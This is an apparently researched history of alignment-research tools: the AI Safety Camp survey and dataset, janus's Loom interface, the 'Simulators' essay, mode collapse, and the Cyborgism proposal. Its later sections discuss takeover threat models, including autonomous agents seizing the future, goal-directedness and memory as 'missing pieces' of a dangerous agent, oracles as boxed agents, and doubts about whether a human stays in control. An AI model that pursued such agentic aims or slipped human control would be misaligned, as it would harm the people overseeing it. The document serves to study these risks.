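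This makes it hard to predict a tool's effect from the hours it would save. By the formula behind Gwern's argument about human speed limits, a tool that doubles reading speed makes someone who reads for 10 per cent of the day only about 5 per cent faster overall. Doubling the interpretability researcher's coding speed would make their work 54 to 60 per cent faster. Coding assistants do far better on this measure, but they would help capabilities researchers just as much, and companies were already building them. A tool that gave good feedback on ideas might be worth more even if it saved no time.

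The team then described several possible tools and asked respondents whether each would make them more productive. Many strongly agreed that they would benefit from an AI version of their favourite alignment researchers that could comment on their drafts. One preferred a combination of all the researchers to any single one. Respondents also liked the idea of summaries, complaining that their reading lists kept growing and that relevant work was hard to find. They were less interested in a mirror of the Alignment Forum where GPT would write the posts and comments, and people would vote on which to copy to the real forum. One respondent thought it sounded entertaining but possibly distracting.

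Some respondents worried that writing assistants would fill the real forum with half-formed thoughts, making readers less likely to notice a good idea from a newcomer. Another respondent wanted the outline expander to develop an argument until it was clear whether it worked, and to repair it if it didn't. They feared that a tool would instead fill the gaps as convincingly as possible. This is a serious problem for a model trained to predict text, because a persuasive bad argument is a likely continuation of a bad outline.

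Respondents also proposed their own tools. One wanted a mathematical specialist that would turn intuitions into formal conjectures and try to prove them. Another described a tool for splitting questions into subquestions, in which a model would offer suggestions and an automated theorem prover would do the hard part. This resembles factored cognition with the researcher doing the splitting. In separate interviews, people asked for answers that cited the relevant papers, comments attached to particular passages of a draft, and a way to see what a new paper added to those they had already read.

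The survey had only 22 respondents. Even if they had been a random sample, a result of 50 per cent would have a margin of error of about 21 percentage points either way. But they chose to answer after seeing the announcement, and people who liked the idea of such tools were probably more likely to do so. Thibodeau also used GPT-3 to pick out the key points from the open-ended answers, so the summaries depend partly on the kind of tool the survey was about.

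The preferences for particular tools are even weaker evidence, because the team had asked respondents to assume that each tool worked, even if that was unrealistic. An AI version of an admired researcher is attractive if its feedback is as good as the researcher's, but nobody had tried one whose feedback was worse. The survey shows that some alignment researchers had the problems it describes, and it gave the team reasonable ideas of what to build. But it doesn't establish how common those problems were in the field, or whether GPT-3 could help with them.

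### The alignment dataset

Alignment research made up only a small part of the data used to train general language models, so Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) collected the field's writing in one place, both to train models on and to search. *Understanding AI alignment research* described the collection that June. It included 2,138 Alignment Forum posts, 707 alignment papers from the preprint server arXiv, 1,326 pieces from blogs and personal websites, 582 wiki entries, 494 transcripts and 23 books. A program downloaded the forum posts. Speech-recognition software transcribed most of the talks and interviews, and contractors corrected the transcripts. The collection contained about 53.5 million words, but roughly 28,000 of its approximately 41,600 items were posts from LessWrong, which also covers many other subjects. Kirchner and colleagues used these posts only for comparison.

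One of Riggs's ideas for training models on the collection was to put the author's username and the post's karma, its score from readers' votes, in front of each text. After training, a user could enter a name and a high score and let the model continue. This would be an easy way to make the simulated researchers that respondents wanted. However, karma measures what forum readers liked, so a model given a high score would imitate popular posts, which can be wrong.

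Kirchner and colleagues also used the forum posts and alignment papers to map the field. They gave the title and abstract of each to SPECTER, a language model for scientific papers, which turned them into a list of 768 numbers. Texts on similar subjects should get similar lists. Many forum posts have no abstract, so their first two to five paragraphs served instead. An algorithm called k-means then sorted the texts into groups. It starts with *k* points as centres, assigns each text to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its texts, and repeats until little changes. In this way it tries to make the following sum small:

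Σⱼ Σ_{x ∈ Cⱼ} ‖x − μⱼ‖²

Here *x* is a text's list of numbers, *Cⱼ* is a group and *μⱼ* is its centre. More groups always allow a smaller sum, so people usually stop adding groups when another would no longer reduce the sum by much. The team chose five groups and admitted the choice was partly subjective.

| Group | Subject | Articles |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alignment | Systems that act in an environment, usually trained by reinforcement learning | 567 |
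| Alignment foundations | Basic concepts and formal theory | 988 |
| Tool alignment | Systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models | 593 |
| AI governance | The politics, economics and ethics of the transition to advanced AI | 383 |
| Value alignment | Learning human preferences and keeping AI from acting against them | 670 |

The algorithm produced the groups, but people chose their names after looking at the most prolific authors and skimming the articles. The sizes in the table are best treated as approximate, because they add up to 3,201, while the forum posts and alignment papers together number 2,845.

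The foundations group was the largest, and a few people wrote a disproportionate share of its articles. Stuart Armstrong had 154. Most foundations work appeared on the Alignment Forum, while work on agents and tools tended to appear as papers. The team concluded in *A descriptive not prescriptive overview of current AI*, its shorter version for the forum, that foundations research was poorly integrated with applied work and remained insular.

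That conclusion fits what other people had observed, but the method may exaggerate the gap. The forum version lists formatting differences between posts and papers as a remaining bias. If SPECTER separates the two partly by how they are written, a subject discussed mostly in posts will look further from the applied papers than it is. When the team later added more papers, some filled the space between foundations and agent alignment. Counting articles also favours questions that are easy to write about, and the map leaves out anything researchers kept private because they thought it dangerous to publish.

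### Finding new papers automatically

According to the collection, the number of alignment papers had fallen sharply after 2019, while forum posts kept increasing. The team suspected that it had missed recent papers, because its list started from a bibliography compiled in 2020. It trained a classifier to look for them. The positive examples were the 707 alignment papers and the negative ones were 1,679 papers that those papers cited but that were not on the list. The classifier gave each paper a score between 0 and 1:

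score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Here *x* is again the list of numbers from SPECTER, and training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. The team trained the model on 80 per cent of the papers and tested it on the rest.

Kirchner and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.75 for their classifier, which means that it would score a randomly chosen alignment paper above a randomly chosen cited paper three times out of four. Guessing would do so half the time. They called the performance good, and it is a fair result for such a simple method, since the cited papers are often close to alignment in subject. Some of them may have been alignment papers missing from the bibliography, in which case scoring them highly was correct but lowered the AUC. The classifier also rejected papers on quantum physics and accepted Alignment Forum posts, but those are much easier tests.

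The team then ran the classifier on every paper in arXiv's artificial intelligence section and kept those that scored above 0.75, a cutoff it chose partly by looking through the results. This added 4,621 papers, more than six times as many as people had selected by hand. With the additions, the number of alignment papers rose as quickly as the number of forum posts. I would not put much weight on that comparison, because the paper gives no error rate for the additions. If the classifier wrongly accepted a constant share of AI papers, the number of those errors would grow as quickly as AI research in general. A classifier like this is more useful for suggesting papers to researchers, who can ignore the irrelevant ones.

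The paper also presented three early prototypes. The first was an interactive map of the literature. The second wrote short summaries using GPT-J, an openly available model with 6 billion parameters that the team had trained further on the collection. The third was a search tool that took the address of a forum post and returned the articles with the most similar lists of numbers. Pressing "Explain" sent the two abstracts to an OpenAI model, which described their similarities and differences.

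The search prototype matched a need from the survey fairly well. One respondent wanted to find out whether somebody had already had the same idea under a different name, which keyword search is bad at. But the paper didn't test whether researchers found anything useful with the prototype, or compare it with an ordinary search engine. A commenter on the March announcement guessed that a summarization model trained on the Alignment Newsletter would not work well even on blog posts.

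The dataset seems to have outlasted the prototypes. Volunteers at StampyAI, a project that answers questions about AI safety, took over maintaining it and added sources such as course readings and selected posts from the Effective Altruism Forum. In *AI Alignment Research Dataset*, StampyAI warns anyone training a model on the data that LessWrong posts give too much weight to doom and existential risk. As of August 2024, StampyAI's file listing, *alignment-research-dataset*, showed no new uploads in the previous nine months or so. The paper has also had some use as a study of the field, and *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) still cites it.

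### Six months' head start

The team was preparing for a more important model than GPT-3. It called this model GPT-(N−1), apparently meaning the last generation before one powerful enough to transform or endanger the world. If interfaces, a supply of data and engineers were already in place, alignment researchers could use the new model well as soon as it came out. The team hoped its tools would be used disproportionately for alignment during the first six months after the release.

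A head start of this kind can help even if everyone gets the same tools in the end. Suppose that the tools multiply the pace of alignment research by *a*, and that capabilities researchers get the same multiplier *h* years later. In the simplified model where advanced systems arrive after a fixed amount of capabilities work, the extra alignment research finished in time is

(a − 1) · h

measured in years of work at the old pace. If the tools double the pace and the head start is half a year, the gain is six months of research. The later period adds nothing, because both kinds of research then speed up equally.

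Riggs used a similar argument to answer the worry that the project was redundant. He accepted that OpenAI, Ought and others had strong commercial reasons to build similar products and might well build better ones. But he argued that a team that already knew how alignment researchers worked could quickly bring each advance into the researchers' work.

The weak point of the team's plan is its assumption that capabilities researchers would be slower. A company can use its new model before anyone outside can, and its engineers need no special interface to start. The plan could give alignment researchers an advantage over the general public, and perhaps over rival companies, but the people building the next model would often have had their own head start. One respondent also thought the most valuable tools on the list needed such capable AI that they might not be useful until it was too late.

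The team also tried to protect the head start by keeping most of the project private, with the dataset as the main exception. It planned to tailor the tools to the safety community, withhold its specific methods, and not release any tool that would also help capabilities research. Riggs agreed that building such tools could do more harm than good, especially if the builders gave them to everybody or had a profit motive, and concluded that only alignment researchers should get them.

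Riggs recognised that even an announcement could reveal something. OpenAI had released a feature that inserted text into the middle of a passage but had not explained how it worked, and people Riggs worked with found a way to do it themselves once they knew it was possible. This supports the team's reluctance to show "flashy demos". It also suggests that secrecy would gain little time if a tool was useful, because other people could guess the method once they heard about the result.

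Keeping the tools private also had a drawback. Ought could cite thousands of monthly users and learn from what they did. A private tool for a small field has few users, and outsiders can't judge whether it works. The team's published material includes no measurement of whether its tools made alignment researchers faster, so it shows that the team intended differential acceleration but not whether the tools achieved it.

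### Half-formed ideas

One respondent doubted that tools for understanding large bodies of scientific literature would speed up alignment research much. They thought such tools might do more for other research, some of it harmful. They saw a bigger obstacle in the difficulty of understanding "weird/half-formed" ideas from a few people who knew what they were doing. They skipped most of the Alignment Forum and followed a handful of authors.

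If they were right, search and summaries address the wrong problem. Someone who reads only five authors already knows where to find the relevant text, and a summary can only compress ideas that an author has written down. The map of the field gives the objection some support, since a few people did write much of the work on foundations. But the map doesn't show whether those people were the ones worth reading, and other respondents complained that they couldn't find or keep up with relevant work. The objection seems strongest for conceptual research. An experimenter looking for a known training method has the more ordinary problem of finding the right paper.

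A different tool might help with half-formed ideas. One respondent said they were bad at understanding other people's writing and got little from it, and wished somebody would sit down and explain everything to them. Another proposed a chatbot that would answer questions about a post. But the chatbot would have to understand an idea that experts found obscure. A model that didn't understand it could still clearly explain a different idea, and a reader who hadn't understood the original would have trouble noticing.

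The team generally replied to such doubts that researchers would be better judges once they had something to try. It thought that language models short of artificial general intelligence might make possible tools that a typical alignment researcher had not imagined, and that current ways of working were probably far from the best. It also suspected that most researchers underrated GPT-3 because they had spent little time with it or prompted it badly. That may have been true, but janus had spent months with the model and still found it too weak to be a great direct help. In December, nine months after the survey opened, the team was still looking forward to feedback from "prototypes people can actually play with".

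## Loom, simulators and the cyborgism proposal, 2020 to February 2023

Before the survey, janus, a member of the AI Safety Camp team, had built Loom, an interface that stores a language model's alternative continuations as a tree, so that a person can choose among them and return later to the ones they passed over. Loom grew out of a computer game, as janus recounts in an appendix to *Cyborgism*.

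### AI Dungeon

In AI Dungeon, a text adventure game, the player types what their character does and a language model writes what happens next. According to janus, it was the only public way to use GPT-3 in the summer of 2020. janus was soon spending hours a day on it, to find out what GPT-3 was like rather than to do research. janus stopped treating the model as a game master and let it write almost uninterrupted, only making small edits or asking it to try again. The results were chaotic for the first month or two, and simulations of historical events turned into surrealism, science fiction or horror. The historical figures stayed recognisable for longer, partly because janus kept rejecting passages that spoiled them.

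The first continuation was usually much worse than the best of several, but every retry took about 15 seconds. janus also often wanted to pursue more than one continuation, which the game didn't allow. Gwern's *Choose-Your-Own-Adventure AI Dungeon Games* describes the same limitation. The possible stories form a tree, but the player sees only one branch and can at most rewind it, because generating all the others would cost too much. janus saved alternatives in linked documents, then in a diagram, and finally wrote a web app that controlled many AI Dungeon games at once and displayed up to a dozen continuations of the same text.

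The writing then improved so much that janus almost believed someone had upgraded the model. Nobody had, and janus attributed the improvement to having more continuations to choose from. In one story, a character interrupted a fight to describe a "Loom of Time" that wove alternative histories together. janus branched the story, steered another character into asking about the Loom, and in one branch got an operating manual for such an interface. This convinced janus that a person could steer the text anywhere without writing a word. janus badly wanted an interface like this and was choosing which passages to keep, so the manual's appearance is less surprising than it sounds. janus acknowledged this influence but still felt that the text contained much more than janus had put into it.

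Some arithmetic helps explain that feeling. Picking one of *N* equally likely continuations supplies log₂ *N* bits of information, which is three bits for eight continuations and fewer than seven for a hundred. A paragraph of English contains far more, so the model supplies nearly all of the detail. But small choices add up, and twenty successive choices among eight continuations select one path out of 8²⁰, or about a billion billion.

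After OpenAI gave janus direct access to GPT-3, janus built Loom. Reynolds and McDonell (2021) brought the idea to academic readers early in *Multiversal views on language models*, which called language models "multiverse generators" and compared them to the human imagination at work on fiction. They drew on several months of designing and testing interfaces for writing with GPT-3. The paper was about writing in general, and janus later used Loom for alignment research, among other things.

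### Using Loom

Loom divides a text into a tree of nodes. Each node holds a segment, and its children hold different continuations of it, so every path down from the first node is a different version of the document. Loom's *glossary / ontology* notes that random sampling produces such trees naturally.

The commands listed in socketteer's *loom*, the program's public code repository, allow a session like this:

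1. The user writes an opening, which becomes the first node.
2. The user sets a number *N*, and the model generates *N* continuations as children of that node.
3. The user reads them and moves to the most promising one. The others stay in the tree, and the user can bookmark, archive or delete them.
4. If the chosen passage needs changes, the user edits it, or saves the edited version alongside the original. If it goes wrong halfway through, the user splits the node at that point and keeps the good half.
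5. The user generates a new set of continuations from there.

Other commands merge a node with its parent, attach it to a different parent or combine whole trees. The user can also give any node a hidden memory, which supplies the model with text that is not part of the story. Another command replaces a token with an alternative to which the model assigned a high probability. A separate display, the "block multiverse", draws possible continuations as blocks whose height shows their probability. The user can click a block to see what might follow it.

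janus usually generated fewer than five continuations at a time but sometimes more than a hundred, depending on how long it took to get a good enough one. The next branch point was seldom more than a paragraph away. janus's own contributions to the text were often only half a sentence or a single word. To develop an idea about alignment, janus would place it in a story, a comment thread or an instruction manual and let the model continue from there.

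The largest of janus's trees had about 10,000 pages, and its longest branch had about 300, so any single version of the text used at most 3 per cent of what the model had written. GPT-3 could process only about five pages at once (at 300 words a page), so janus had to remember how a 300-page branch had begun.

### How selection improves the text

An invented example shows how much selection can do. Suppose that 10 per cent of the paragraphs a model writes are good enough to keep. The chance that ten samples include at least one good paragraph is

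1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

If the user generates ten samples for each of five successive paragraphs, the chance of getting at least one good sample for every paragraph is 0.65⁵, or about 12 per cent. With only one sample per paragraph, it is 0.1⁵, or 0.001 per cent.

| Method | Paragraphs generated | Chance of five good paragraphs in a row |
|---|---|---|
| One complete draft | 5 | 0.001% |
| Ten complete drafts | 50 | 0.01% |
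| Ten samples for each paragraph | up to 50 | 12% |

Ten complete five-paragraph drafts contain as much text as ten samples of each paragraph, but one bad paragraph spoils a whole draft. Selecting after every paragraph removes mistakes before the model can build on them. If one paragraph in ten is good, a user who resamples each paragraph until a good one appears will need about 50 samples on average to finish the passage, whereas a user who generates only complete drafts will need about 100,000 drafts. Harder tasks also require more samples. If only 1 per cent of paragraphs are good, a hundred samples have just a 63 per cent chance of including one.

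The calculation assumes that the samples are independent, which is only roughly true, and that the user recognises a good paragraph. A good paragraph probably makes the next one more likely to be good, because the model continues in the manner of the text before it, and this would raise the 12 per cent. But if the prompt contains a mistaken idea, all ten samples may develop the same mistake.

Recognising a good paragraph is a harder problem. Suppose the user accepts every good paragraph but also one in ten of the bad ones. The share of accepted paragraphs that are really good is then

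0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 0.53

and the chance that all five are good falls to about 4 per cent, even if the user generates as many samples as they like. When janus wrote fiction, janus's own taste was the standard. In alignment research a persuasive paragraph can be wrong, and one respondent to the AI Safety Camp survey had named not knowing whether an idea was any good as their biggest bottleneck. Loom would give that person more ideas to be unsure about.

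Selection also takes time, since the user in the example may have to read fifty paragraphs to keep five. Loom makes generating and storing text much quicker, but it doesn't make anyone read or think faster, so the human speed limit that Gwern described still applies.

### Simulators

janus published an explanation of this behaviour in September 2022 as "Simulators", an essay written at Conjecture, an AI safety company led by Connor Leahy. Scott Alexander later summarised it on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. Earlier theorists had expected advanced AI to take the form of an agent, an oracle or a genie, which carries out an order and waits for the next. janus argued that GPT-3 was none of these.

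A simulation has a state and a rule for changing it. For GPT-3, the state is the text so far, and each round of prediction and sampling adds one token. No step compares the text with a desired ending and corrects its course. janus compared the model to the laws of physics. A student taking an exam obeys those laws, but we attribute a wrong answer to the student rather than to physics. In the same way, a character in generated text, which janus called a simulacrum, may have beliefs and plans that don't belong to the model.

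The way developers train a base model gives some reason to believe this. Training adjusts the model to reduce the following quantity over documents that people have already written:

L = − Σᵢ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Each term measures how well the model predicted one token. Whatever the model predicted, it makes its next prediction from the document's actual text, so during training it gains nothing by steering towards an easier or more desirable continuation. *Cyborgism* calls this kind of prediction myopic, but adds that the network may still do some calculations early because they will help with later tokens. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model writes the text itself and receives a score for the result, so it can learn to steer towards whatever scores well.

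This argument is about what training encourages and doesn't establish what a particular network computes, a gap janus filled by relying on long experience with GPT-3. A simulator without goals can still produce harmful text, since it can continue a schemer's plans as readily as an honest person's. The cyborgism proposal needed a narrower claim, that a base model has no aims of its own that persist from one prompt to the next and compete with those of the person using it.

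### Useful weaknesses

*Cyborgism*, which Nicholas Kees and janus published in February 2023, described GPT as an alien intelligence badly suited to being a research assistant. Developers were trying to remove the properties that made it perform poorly in that role, but Kees and janus thought those properties could be useful if a person steered the model.

One such property is divergence. A base model's sensitivity to small changes in the prompt is a nuisance in an assistant that should stay on task, but it lets a researcher steer the model down any line of thought. Short memory is also useful, because a model starts afresh with each new prompt, while people find it hard to forget how they have been thinking about a problem. And although researchers can't save a productive state of mind, they can save a prompt that led to good ideas and use it again.

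A base model can also switch between characters, writing first as a proposal's author and then as a hostile reviewer. It can work from an impossible premise and develop the consequences. Kees and janus found that ChatGPT did this much less readily. People already imagine how their friends would see a problem, and a model could supply many more perspectives.

High variance helps when only the best result matters, as it does for a researcher using Loom, who can throw away bad samples. A company that sells a chatbot to the public has to worry about its worst answers. In an invented example, one model writes paragraphs with an average quality of 6 and a standard deviation of 0.5, while another averages 5 with a standard deviation of 2. The first is better for someone who wants a single answer. But if quality follows a normal distribution, the best of ten samples is on average about 1.54 standard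 deviations above the mean, which is about 6.8 for the first model and 8.1 for the second.

That advantage again depends on the researcher recognising the best sample, and variance can't make up for an ability the model lacks. A hundred attempts at a proof don't help if none of them is close. The method is better suited to exploring concepts, because a flawed paragraph may still give the reader a good idea. Kees and janus also wanted to leave the weaknesses alone for safety reasons, because they thought fixing them would mean building agents.

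### Base models and mode collapse

janus worked almost entirely with base models such as davinci, the original GPT-3, and code-davinci-002. Tuned models expected a conversation or an instruction, and their continuations were often too similar to be worth choosing between. If ten samples are nearly identical, the user has in effect only one.

The evidence for this appeared in November 2022 in Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse*, in which janus compared davinci with text-davinci-002, the tuned model that Ought used in its experiments on iterated decomposition. Mode collapse is a drastic bias towards particular continuations. When asked "are bugs real?", davinci gave a wide range of replies, but text-davinci-002 kept replying that there was no one answer, and often gave the next token of this reply a probability above 99 per cent.

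The model may have learned to be tactful about controversial questions, but that wouldn't explain its random numbers. When janus asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. When the prompt described the roll of a fair die, text-davinci-002 favoured the highest number. But the wording mattered a good deal. When the prompt was a Python session about to print a random number, text-davinci-002 spread its probability more evenly than davinci did.

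*Mysteries of mode collapse* also reports that text-davinci-002 returned to its usual answers after an interruption. janus inserted a sentence into the reply about bugs, saying that some people naively mistake shadows for substance. The model accommodated the new sentence and then ended exactly as before, by leaving the matter up to the individual. janus called such endings attractors and found none in the base model. Attractors make Loom much less useful, because the user can choose a different branch and still reach the same ending. janus noted that returning to the same ending looked more like the behaviour of an agent with a goal than that of a simulator, but did not claim to know what the resemblance meant.

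Some people suggested simply raising the temperature, a setting that makes sampling more random. At temperature *T*, the program replaces each token's probability *pᵢ* with

pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

Raising the temperature to 1.4 made little difference to the replies about bugs, but at 1.9 they soon turned into nonsense. This can happen because a higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more probable, whether they are sensible or absurd. Suppose, for illustration, that the most likely token has a probability of 99 per cent, ten sensible alternatives have 0.1 per cent each, and 50,000 absurd ones have a ten-millionth of a per cent each. At a temperature of 1.9, the sensible alternatives rise to a combined 12 per cent and the absurd ones to 42 per cent.

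janus had originally blamed RLHF for all this, but text-davinci-002 turned out not to have gone through RLHF. In *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, janus corrected the claim and changed the post's title. OpenAI had used a related method, fine-tuning the model on samples that people rated highly.

*RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a later post from Conjecture, then tested text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. This model did not settle on 97. The post measured variety by entropy,

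H = − Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

which is zero if the model is certain of one number and about 6.7 bits if all 101 numbers are equally likely. Across four prompts, the base model's entropy was not consistently higher than that of the tuned models. The post also reran one of janus's stranger examples, a story about a lawyer for a chatbot that had kept ending with the narrator walking out. With davinci, someone left in six of ten continuations. The test used a temperature of 0.3, however, which itself makes the samples more alike. The post suggested that RLHF may preserve variety better than other tuning, because it usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the base model's probabilities.

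Gwern replied that the variety of single tokens is the wrong thing to measure. A model can have many ways to word each sentence and still end every story with a wedding party, as one tuned model apparently did. Gwern had also found text-davinci-003 worse than text-davinci-002 at producing varied poetry, and both worse than davinci. That is one user's impression, but the point about measurement is a good one, because someone choosing between paragraphs in Loom cares whether the ideas differ, and ten paraphrases of one idea can score well on token entropy. The Conjecture post had tried to measure differences in meaning, but the tool rated similar passages as far apart.

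Later work supports janus's preference for base models better than the original explanation did. *Predicting vs. Acting* (2024) found that RLHF models were worse than base models at predicting ordinary text, even after further training to recover the ability, and that they seemed to concentrate probability on a smaller set of text. It also suggested that this concentration may help a model plan a long piece of writing. Gwern's *Generative AI mode collapse* attributes the loss of variety to instruction tuning as well as RLHF. Base models thus had an advantage for exploration, though a researcher who wants one coherent draft might reasonably prefer a tuned model.

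### The cyborg and the plan to train more of them

Leahy coined the term "cyborgism", and he and Daniel Clothiaux were among those at Conjecture who helped develop the ideas behind the proposal. Kees and janus defined a cyborg as a human-in-the-loop system in which a person operates GPT with specialised tools and understands the model well enough to predict its behaviour to some extent. The person need not be the more knowledgeable or productive partner, but human preferences alone must direct the thinking. At the opposite extreme, a person gives an order to a genie, which works out how to carry it out.

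On this definition, using a base model is not enough. Kees and janus compared prompting to rolling a ball across uneven ground. The ball's path follows strict laws, but the further it rolls, the harder it is to predict where it will end up. Someone who asks for ten pages and accepts them has barely steered the output. janus usually branched after a paragraph or less, which kept each continuation short, and practice made the results easier to predict.

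The first of the plan's two parts was to build more interfaces like Loom, which would let people interact with the model as a simulator without changing its nature. Loom could already colour tokens by how strongly the model predicted them, and Kees and janus wanted to show the operator more. A cheaper model might explore the likely continuations in advance. Interpretability tools might reveal how early in its calculation the network had reached a prediction, or whether it was using distant parts of a text or only the last few words. If researchers could find the hidden variables that shaped the text, operators might adjust them directly.

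The other part was to train alignment researchers to steer the model with such tools and do serious research with it. *Cyborgism* says much less about how to do this. Generating many continuations of the same prompt would teach people how the model behaves, as it had taught janus. Operators could be tested by having them predict what a prompt will produce before they run it, but *Cyborgism* reports no such test. Without one, it is hard to tell whether an operator controls the model well or has just learned to like what it produces.

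Kees and janus hoped for new kinds of thinking, such as spotting resemblances between distant problems and translating an argument from one researcher's concepts into another's. Such translation could have helped with the half-formed ideas that one survey respondent found hard to understand, though a fluent mistranslation would be difficult to catch.

The longer-term vision was a "neocortex prosthesis", meaning a language model that works almost as an extra part of the operator's brain. It rests on the theory that the brain learns mainly by prediction and contains a generative model similar to GPT. *Cyborgism* calls the similarity its most tenuous claim and admits to having no background in neuroscience behind it. It labels the following steps extremely speculative:

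1. Learn to use GPT as people use their own imagination, for instance to hear a friend's likely advice, to produce many ideas and discard most of them, or to picture a plan having failed and ask why.
2. Build tools such as Loom that make this quicker and easier.
3. Use records of these sessions to tune models, perhaps a separate one for each person, so that they fit better with how the operator thinks.
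4. Let people share their personal models and so collaborate more closely, in what *Cyborgism* calls "hiveminds".
5. Add signals other than text, such as recordings of brain activity, eye tracking and augmented-reality displays.

Researchers could try the first two steps immediately, even if the theory of the brain was wrong. The third step, tuning a model, fits awkwardly with the proposal's long argument for leaving base models alone. janus also wanted to train models on personal data and human feedback. Tuning is compatible with that argument if the tuned model remains a simulator and only predicts a narrower kind of text. Kees and janus acknowledged that careless tuning could turn into ordinary capabilities research, but they had no test to show when it had.

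### What janus gained from GPT-3

Kees and janus described much of the evidence for cyborgism as anecdotal, and most of it came from janus. janus admitted that GPT-3 had not been much direct help with alignment research, and had not even helped much with writing "Simulators". But it had suggested elaborate schemes for using human or AI feedback. According to a running joke, whenever a collaborator proposed an idea, GPT had already proposed it to janus days or months earlier. janus said this was basically true, but it is weak evidence that GPT was useful, because a tree of thousands of pages contains many ideas, and the good one is easier to find after somebody else has pointed it out.

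janus valued the indirect benefits more, and one of these was practice in steering GPT-3. janus thought this skill didn't depend mainly on GPT-3's temporary weaknesses. It was therefore expected to carry over to stronger models, which would be more useful for research, though this was still a forecast in February 2023.

Long hours with language models seem to have taught heavy users something about them that standard tests missed. In 2020, janus wrote about chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, about two years before the technique became widely known. Other heavy users also noticed it early. That knowledge was useful for alignment research, but chain-of-thought prompting also made models more capable, and capabilities researchers could use it just as well.

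janus also thought that people who worked this closely with a model would notice strange behaviour that others missed, and gave mode collapse as an example. It is a good example, because the loss of variety was real and janus described it in detail before most people were studying it. But janus had also spent months telling dozens of people that RLHF was the cause in text-davinci-002. Long experience with the model had helped janus to see that something was wrong, but finding out why required information about its training that only OpenAI had.

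## Why human direction was thought safer, and the objections

GPT-3 had given janus only modest direct help with research, so the case for cyborgism depended heavily on safety. Kees and janus expected that, unless people coordinated, one or more powerful autonomous agents would eventually take control of the long-term future from humanity. They wanted to get as much useful thinking as possible out of language models before then, without making that happen sooner. They thought the usual plans for automated research assistants served both aims poorly.

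### The missing parts

*Cyborgism* lists four properties that GPT lacked and would need to replace a human researcher. Suppose a laboratory wants a model to spend a week running experiments on a neural network. If a run fails, the model has to find another way to get the result (goal-directedness). On Friday it still has to take account of what happened on Monday (long-term coherence). It has to keep track of which files and computers exist (grounding in reality), and it mustn't behave oddly in unfamiliar situations (robustness).

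A model with all four properties would make a good research assistant, but it would also be well equipped to pursue an aim nobody wanted it to have, since persistence and a good memory help with almost any aim. Kees and janus therefore called these properties "missing pieces" of a powerful agent and regarded work to supply them as capabilities research, even if an alignment team did it.

"Cyborgism" also makes an argument about timing. Until developers give a model goals, memory and knowledge of the world, it is useful as an assistant only for narrow tasks. By the time an assistant can transform research, developers are probably close to building an agent that threatens everyone, which leaves little time to use the assistant. If a person supplies the goals, memory and knowledge instead, researchers can start immediately with the model as it is.

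The size of this advantage depends on how much a person and a base model can achieve together. For example, if an automated assistant tripled the pace of alignment research but was available only for the last year before dangerous agents arrived, it would add two years' worth of research at the old pace. A cyborg who worked 50 per cent faster for five years would add two and a half years' worth, but one who worked 20 per cent faster would add only one.

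Under this arithmetic, researchers could still work as cyborgs for four years and use the assistant in the fifth. Avoiding assistants helps only if it delays the dangerous agents, and a few dozen alignment researchers could not delay them much. OpenAI and its competitors had commercial reasons to supply the missing parts anyway. The argument therefore gives alignment researchers a stronger reason to avoid doing this work themselves than to expect a longer period of safety.

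This view also makes some fixes look more suspect than they are. Kees and janus thought that OpenAI tuned its models partly to avoid embarrassing headlines, a concern that alignment researchers could ignore. A commenter objected that a model which states that men are doctors and women are nurses has an inaccurate picture of the world, and that researchers would want this fixed too. Correcting such an error doesn't obviously make a model more like an agent.

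### Oracles and genies

One could try to avoid the problem by building an oracle or a genie instead of an agent, but Kees and janus objected to the research this would require. They did not try to settle whether such systems would be safer to use than agents.

A genie needs every skill that an agent needs, and differs mainly in stopping after each order. An oracle only answers questions, but developers would have to make it try to answer them correctly, which a base model doesn't do. A good oracle also has to work through subquestions without losing track, know the current facts and make few mistakes. Kees and janus concluded that an oracle was much like an agent in a box with a narrow channel to the outside. The AI Safety Camp team, which included janus, had named oracles among the long-term possibilities it hoped for, and by this reasoning they would be dangerous.

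The argument fits Elicit less well. Elicit answered questions, but a human-written program kept it on track from one step to the next, and the model itself only had to manage short tasks. Ought had supplied long-term coherence without relying on the model or the user for it. Kees and janus could reply that a program which strings model calls together is itself a step towards an agent. That would be fair if the program also chose its own next steps, but Elicit's program in 2022 mostly followed a fixed sequence.

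The three groups thus expected safety to come from different places:

| Proposal | What the person does | What the model does | Where safety is said to come from | What must be true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ought's Elicit | Developers design and check the steps; users ask questions and inspect the evidence | Carries out short, separate tasks | People understand every step, and nobody trains the steps on the final result | Hard questions can be split up, and serious errors show in individual steps |
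| AI Safety Camp tools | Chooses problems and judges the suggestions | Searches, summarises, drafts and criticises | Alignment researchers get the tools first | The tools work, and capabilities researchers take longer to get equally good ones |
| Cyborgism | Chooses the direction every paragraph or so | Predicts many possible continuations | The model has no lasting goals of its own | The person really steers, recognises good ideas and keeps the methods from spreading |

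The conditions in the last column are quite independent of each other. A process that people understand perfectly may help capabilities research as much as alignment research, and a private tool may mislead the few people who have it.

### Who steers

David Krueger, a machine learning researcher, objected that nobody knew how to say whether a person who had become part of such a system was still in control of it. He considered this the most fundamental objection to becoming a cyborg. The reply on behalf of *Cyborgism* accepted that this mattered, but asked whether cyborgs were worse in this respect than other human-in-the-loop systems. It also said that finding ways to keep the person fully in control was the whole point. That is a reasonable research aim, but the safety argument already relied on the person being in control.

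Kees and janus had partly conceded the point in their list of ideas for further work. They saw a significant risk of building systems in which the human was not the source of agency, because nobody had stated the relevant intuitions about agency precisely. Until somebody did, the agenda would rely on the good judgement of the people carrying it out.

Another commenter, who was enthusiastic about cyborgism, thought the claim that the human does the steering captured an important truth but was false without qualification. The model also affects the direction whenever it writes a passage. It has learned from human writing which ideas tend to follow which, and the characters it writes sometimes seem to pursue goals.

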